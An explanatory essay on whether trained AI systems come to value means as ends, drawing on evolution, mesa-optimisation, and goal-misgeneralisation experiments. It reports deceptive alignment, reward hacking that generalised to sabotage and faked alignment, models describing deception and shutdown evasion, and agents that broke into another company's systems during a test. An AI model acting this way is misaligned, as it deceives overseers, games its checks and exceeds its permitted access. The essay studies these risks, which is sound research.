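Humans' departure from reproductive fitness may not last. People who want many children tend to have more of them, and if this desire is partly genetic, it should spread. *Evolution Fertility and the Ageing Population* models a population after an environmental change has reduced fertility. In the model, genes linked to higher fertility become more common, and the birth rate rises again. The paper suggests that a then-recent rise in birth rates in developed countries was the start of a return to above-replacement fertility, but birth rates in many of these countries have since fallen.

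Selection might be slow to reverse a fall in family size. Suppose half of all women have one child and half have three, so the average is two. Three-quarters of the children then come from families of three, and the average child comes from a family of 2.5 children. If a tenth of this difference of 0.5 passes to the next generation through genes, average family size rises by only 0.05 per generation, or about 0.2 in a century. Finnish families shrank by more than three children in about two centuries, so changes in how people live can outpace selection at this rate.

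Geneticists have found signs that selection continues in modern populations. A 2023 study of genes linked to reproductive success, described by the University of Cambridge, found ongoing selection in a region of the genome called FADS, which had also been under selection in Europe for thousands of years. The reason for this selection is still unclear, and the study covered only people of European ancestry.

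If selection raises birth rates again, it could do so by strengthening the wish for babies or the dislike of contraception, without making people want reproductive fitness itself. Either would be another built-in goal, which a new technology could also separate from reproduction.

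## Do trained AI systems turn means into ends?

Natural selection favoured animals that left descendants, and it produced animals that want food, sex and status. AI systems trained on a reward might likewise come to want things that merely coincided with it during training. Turner similarly argues that learners don't usually want reward itself.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues developed this idea in detail in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They distinguish what a system was optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through options, such as plans, for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. By this definition, the chess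 computer Deep Blue was an optimiser, but most image classifiers are not.

Training is also a search, through the possible settings of a neural network's parameters. If it finds a network that does some searching of its own, there are two optimisers, and they may have different objectives. Hubinger and colleagues call the inner one a mesa-optimiser, though "learned optimiser" is plainer. In symbols:

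θ* = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax E[O_learned(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π for its policy. The learned optimiser selects the policy that scores highest on its own objective, O_learned. Training selects the parameters whose policy scores highest on the base objective, O_base. This has the same form as Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward function.

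Training never checks the learned objective directly. If an agent gets a reward for reaching doors and every door in training is red, it may learn to seek red things instead of doors, and this will show only when it meets a blue door.

### Two cleaning robots

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that developers train to clean floors, but whose learned objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. Sweeping makes floors clean, so the robot scores well in training. Hubinger and colleagues call this side-effect alignment, because clean floors are a side effect of pursuing the robot's objective. If the robot later has a chance to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do so in order to sweep again.

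Another robot's objective is to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, so this robot also scores well. Then it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. The robot's behavior in training is an example of instrumental alignment, because it pursues the base objective, cleaning the floor, as an instrumental goal.

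Only the sweeper has turned a means into an end. It resembles a hungry animal, because sweeping leads to clean floors much as eating leads to offspring. The dust collector still cleans the floor only as a means, and it stops as soon as it finds a better one. A robot could also want something that is neither a cause nor an effect of clean floors. For example, a robot that liked the sound of its own motor would clean well in training, because running the motor produces both the sound and the clean floor.

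A mistaken belief can also hide a bad objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that wants as little matter as possible to exist and believes that vacuuming destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. In the most worrying case, which they call deceptive alignment, a learned optimiser understands the base objective but pursues it only because doing well in training serves some other goal. Its behaviour in training might give no sign of a problem.

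### Why training might settle for a proxy

Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the agent gets reward when the lamp lights. An agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants light will both press as often as they can. Although the timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, training that selects agents only by what they do would not favor the one that wants light.

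A proxy can also save the agent work. A child born with a dislike of pain doesn't have to work out how a stubbed toe might affect its chance of reproducing. Hubinger and colleagues think training could favour proxies for the same reason, especially in complex environments, where working out what serves the base objective takes more effort and there are more proxies to choose from. The proxy has to stay reliably connected to the base objective throughout training, but it doesn't have to afterwards.

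They caution that nobody has a complete theory of when a learned optimiser will have the wrong objective, and that the conditions under which training produces learned optimisers at all are poorly understood. They use evolution as an illustration and as proof that such things can happen, but don't expect the comparison to hold up if examined closely.

### Is evolution the right comparison?

Other writers have put more weight on the comparison with evolution. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical essay, describes their argument as saying that evolution is like the loss function, the score that training tries to minimise. Humans don't want to do well on evolution's score, so AI systems won't want to do well on theirs. This argument doesn't need evolution to have goals, though the essay objects that it has none.

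A more serious objection is that natural selection and training act on different things. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steve Byrnes prefers the following comparison.

| Humans | A game-playing AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the agent |
| Learning within one lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

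In the right-hand column, the only counterpart to evolution is the engineers who write the code. Byrnes is mainly predicting that people will build human-level AI by designing the learning algorithm themselves, just as the designers of flying machines studied wings and air instead of breeding better flyers.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope adds that for most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. He is arguing against the forecast that AI systems' abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did. He thinks human abilities took off once people could pass on a useful amount of knowledge to the next generation. AI developers have never faced this problem, because they use most of their computing power to train one large model, not to test millions of short-lived ones.

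Genes can influence a person's wants only indirectly, by shaping how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't differ in how much they cared about it, and selection can't favour a trait that doesn't vary. Hubinger and colleagues add that early humans could see food and feel pain but couldn't learn from their senses that DNA existed. To want fitness, they would have needed an inborn model of it. A language model, by contrast, learns from a great deal of text about what its developers want, so training at least has the right concept to work with.

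Developers can also inspect a trained agent and correct it. If an agent trained with red doors ignores blue ones, they can add blue doors and train it again. In natural selection, nobody tests the animals in advance like this. Some people therefore think training is more like selective breeding, in which a breeder who sees an unwanted trait can stop breeding from the animals that have it.

Defenders of the comparison reply that one example is enough to show that selecting for something needn't produce an agent that wants it, whatever the mechanism. Comparing training with human learning leads to a similar conclusion, since people also come to want things other than reward, as Turner argued. But people's values have a lot in common with what they have found rewarding. Human learning therefore suggests that trained systems may want something other than reward but fairly close to what was rewarded.

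Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training differs from natural selection and draw a more pessimistic conclusion. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), another supplement to their book, points out that selection had to fit the instructions for the brain into a genome of about 750 megabytes, which could not hold a complete guide to when lying is safe. It was simpler to produce people who looked honest by making them really care about honesty. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts all of a network's billions of parameters, so it has room for a huge number of separate patterns of behaviour. A system can also learn to predict what friendly people say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without being drunk.

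This is a good reason not to expect training to repeat the particular steps that made people honest. It is a weaker reason to expect bad goals, because a network that can learn many patterns can also learn the goal its developers intended. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* goes further and argues that if the comparison with evolution holds at all, AI systems should be much more likely to do what they were selected for. Byrnes doesn't claim that his comparison makes AI safer, and he expects very difficult problems with learned goals either way.

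The difference between selection and training may also shrink when a model reasons at great length about a hard problem. While reasoning, the model can learn things that its developers never trained into it, which makes it something like a learner produced by another learning process.

Evolution therefore shows that an agent's ends can differ from the base objective, but not how often this happens in AI systems. To learn that, we need evidence from trained systems, which is easy to overinterpret. An agent may use a means because it needs it, as any competent agent would. It may pursue a means that has become useless, but lose little by doing so. Or it may pursue the means so strongly that it fails to achieve the end. Only the last of these is a serious failure, and none of them proves that the agent wants the means for its own sake.

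### Agents that collected spare keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the classic experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new environment stays competent but pursues something other than what its developers intended. Such an agent is not just confused, and the problem can occur even when the reward is exactly right.

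In one experiment, an agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, but collecting keys earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent typically went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying, and spent the rest of the episode on this instead of opening the remaining chests.

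An invented example shows why training might do little to prevent means from turning into ends. Suppose each object is five steps from the last, each chest is worth 1 point, and a reward loses 5% of its value for every step of delay. One agent opens a chest as soon as it has a key, while another collects every key first.

| Maze | Opens chests promptly | Collects every key first | Lost by collecting keys first |
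|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 2 keys, 4 chests | 0.96 | 0.82 | 14% |
| Test: 4 keys, 2 chests | 0.96 | 0.49 | 49% |

The key collector does nearly as well in training, and it may be easier to produce because keys give the learner an early target. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same contrast to design its mazes. Most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguish an agent that seeks only chests from one that seeks both keys and chests. Most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests do distinguish them, because the agent that seeks both makes long detours for keys.

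Most of the time, then, the keys-and-chests agents collected keys they had no use for and were late to open the chests. When they chased the pictures of keys, they came closer to losing the goal of opening chests altogether.

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent gets reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right was a means of getting it. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

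This agent's goal is hard to identify because its two parts favoured different behaviour and neither tracked the coin. One part estimated the value of each situation. Its estimates were highest at the wall where the coin usually stood, which favoured staying there, and having a coin in view made no clear difference to them. The other part chose actions, and it moved the agent to the right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

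These experiments are also not devaluation tests, because the agents were fixed networks that turned each image into an action and had no chance to learn that anything had changed. The agents are perhaps more like a rat that keeps pressing a lever after long training than a person who has come to love collecting keys. Langosco and colleagues say that their results don't demonstrate learned optimisers.

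Developers could correct the failure in CoinRun quite easily. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were much better at finding it in new places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. A similar problem was harder to correct in a maze where agents had to find a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese near the upper right corner kept heading for that corner unless the cheese had been placed across quite a large region during training.

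These corrections worked because the researchers knew which proxy to separate from the intended goal. In another maze, an agent learned to go to a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, and the researchers would have had to anticipate that question to settle it.

### A language model and a key that opened nothing

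Language models usually get their goal from a prompt, and their training text describes many other tasks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in small grid worlds. The model received the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal.

In one version, the model needed a key to get through a locked door on the way to the goal. It fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. This shows that the model can use a means to an end, but a planner that didn't value keys in themselves would also fetch the key.

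When the researchers then removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It reached the goal almost every time, and fewer than 3% of its moves were poor, but three-quarters of those poor moves took it towards the key.

A third version had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed through a useless key. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without the key.

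| What the test could show | Result |
|---|---|
| The model uses a means it needs | It took the key in 100% of runs |
| It pursues a useless means | It took the key in 17% of runs with no door |
| It does so at the cost of the end | Its success rate was 4.1 percentage points lower with a useless key |

The evidence gets weaker from one row to the next. With about 100 runs in each condition, a difference of 4.1 percentage points amounts to about four runs, which could easily be chance. So the model was drawn to useless keys, but it isn't clear that this made it fail more often.

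The model could also have been drawn to the key without wanting it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt's stated goal didn't always override this association. The model's instructions also explained what the symbols for the key and the door meant, which may have made the key seem important. Or the model may have picked up the key as a precaution, as a human player might without knowing what it was for.

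On some detours, the model may have been heading for the goal but representing the grid incorrectly. In a separate set of grids without keys, the researchers trained small networks to use the model's internal activity to reconstruct where it seemed to represent itself, the walls and the goal. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one.

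### Does reinforcement learning add instrumental behaviour?

If optimising for reward encourages agents to seek power or avoid shutdown, models should show more of this behaviour as reinforcement learning goes on. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The model first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to favour preferred answers over rejected ones (preference training). It then underwent reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check the answer, such as mathematics.

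At each stage, the researchers gave the model the same 76 written scenarios. In one, the model is in charge of organising a climate conference that influential sceptics may disrupt, and is asked for its plans, including steps that people might not notice. The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each answer showed instrumental behaviour, such as deceiving people or evading shutdown.

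| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose from 25.0% to 46.1% and then fell to 11.8%. Most of the rise had happened by the end of preference training, so reinforcement learning explains little of it. The peak also appears at only one checkpoint, step 200, where the count was 35 of 76 answers, compared with 26 at the checkpoint before and 29 at the one after. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at the peak, little better than chance.

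The fall is better supported. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final stage, the model stopped giving instrumental answers in 13 scenarios and started giving them in only 3. The judges agreed on 88% of the final model's answers. The rate of instrumental answers also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, although the researchers tested only its first and last stages.

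Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a program that checks mathematics gives a model little reason to gather resources or deceive anyone. Later training may also have made such answers less common without removing whatever produced them. The limit on answer length is another possible explanation. The researchers cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, and models often reason for longer as this kind of training goes on, so some later answers may have stopped before the model reached its plan.

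Whatever the explanation, this study can't show means turning into ends. A model that proposes to mislead the sceptics is planning for the goal in its instructions, and its answer is no evidence that it would mislead them without that goal. The scenarios test whether a model will describe certain means, not whether it pursues a means that is no longer useful, as the test with the keys does.

### Training that rewards cheating

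Training sometimes rewards a model for cheating, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this teaches the model only a narrow trick or changes how it behaves much more widely. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat. It also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and sabotage work, though the training had rewarded none of these.

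When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider bad behaviour largely disappeared. The reward alone therefore didn't determine what the model learned, and whether cheating broke a rule seems to have mattered too. The results are evidence that rewarding an exploit can change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations, but they don't show that the model came to value cheating for its own sake.

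In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked.

### Telling an end from a plan, a habit or a cue

An agent might study its scorer because it wants a higher score, because training has made this a habit, because something in the prompt drew its attention to the scorer, or because it has come to want such knowledge for its own sake. To tell explanations like these apart, researchers would need to control how a model first encounters a means and then make that means no longer useful.

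Researchers could train a language model on mazes in which doors are opened by an object with a made-up name, such as "dax", which, unlike "key", has no associations from earlier training. They could train a second copy for just as long on mazes where daxes appear but do nothing. Then they could tell both copies that daxes no longer open anything, and show them that this is true.

| What drives the model | When daxes become useless | When it can get a dax only in an unfamiliar way | The copy for which daxes were scenery |
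|---|---|---|---|
| A plan to reach the goal | Ignores them | Doesn't bother | Ignores them |
| A habit | Keeps collecting them in the old way | Doesn't try | Ignores them |
| A cue in the prompt | Collects them when the prompt draws attention to them | May try if the prompt draws attention to them | Collects them too |
| A learned end | Keeps collecting them | Learns the new way | Ignores them |

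If the researchers make each dax take more steps to reach, a model that has learned to pursue daxes as an end should also give up some of its reward to collect them, and it should collect fewer as the number of steps increases.

The test works only if the model's predictions reflect what the researchers tell it. Rats did not work harder for a food when hungry until they had tasted it while hungry, and a model may also need some experience of useless daxes before its plans stop including them. To check, researchers can ask the model to predict whether a dax will open a door, and count only the runs in which it answers correctly.

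A deceptively aligned model would be harder to detect, because if it wanted daxes but recognised the test, it could leave them alone and look like a planner. Researchers would have to find something inside the model that represents the value of a dax, change it, and see whether the model's choices change. Arghal and colleagues tried a simpler version with the positions of the agent and the goal. They could read a rough map from a single layer of the network, but could change the model's moves only by altering all the layers at once.
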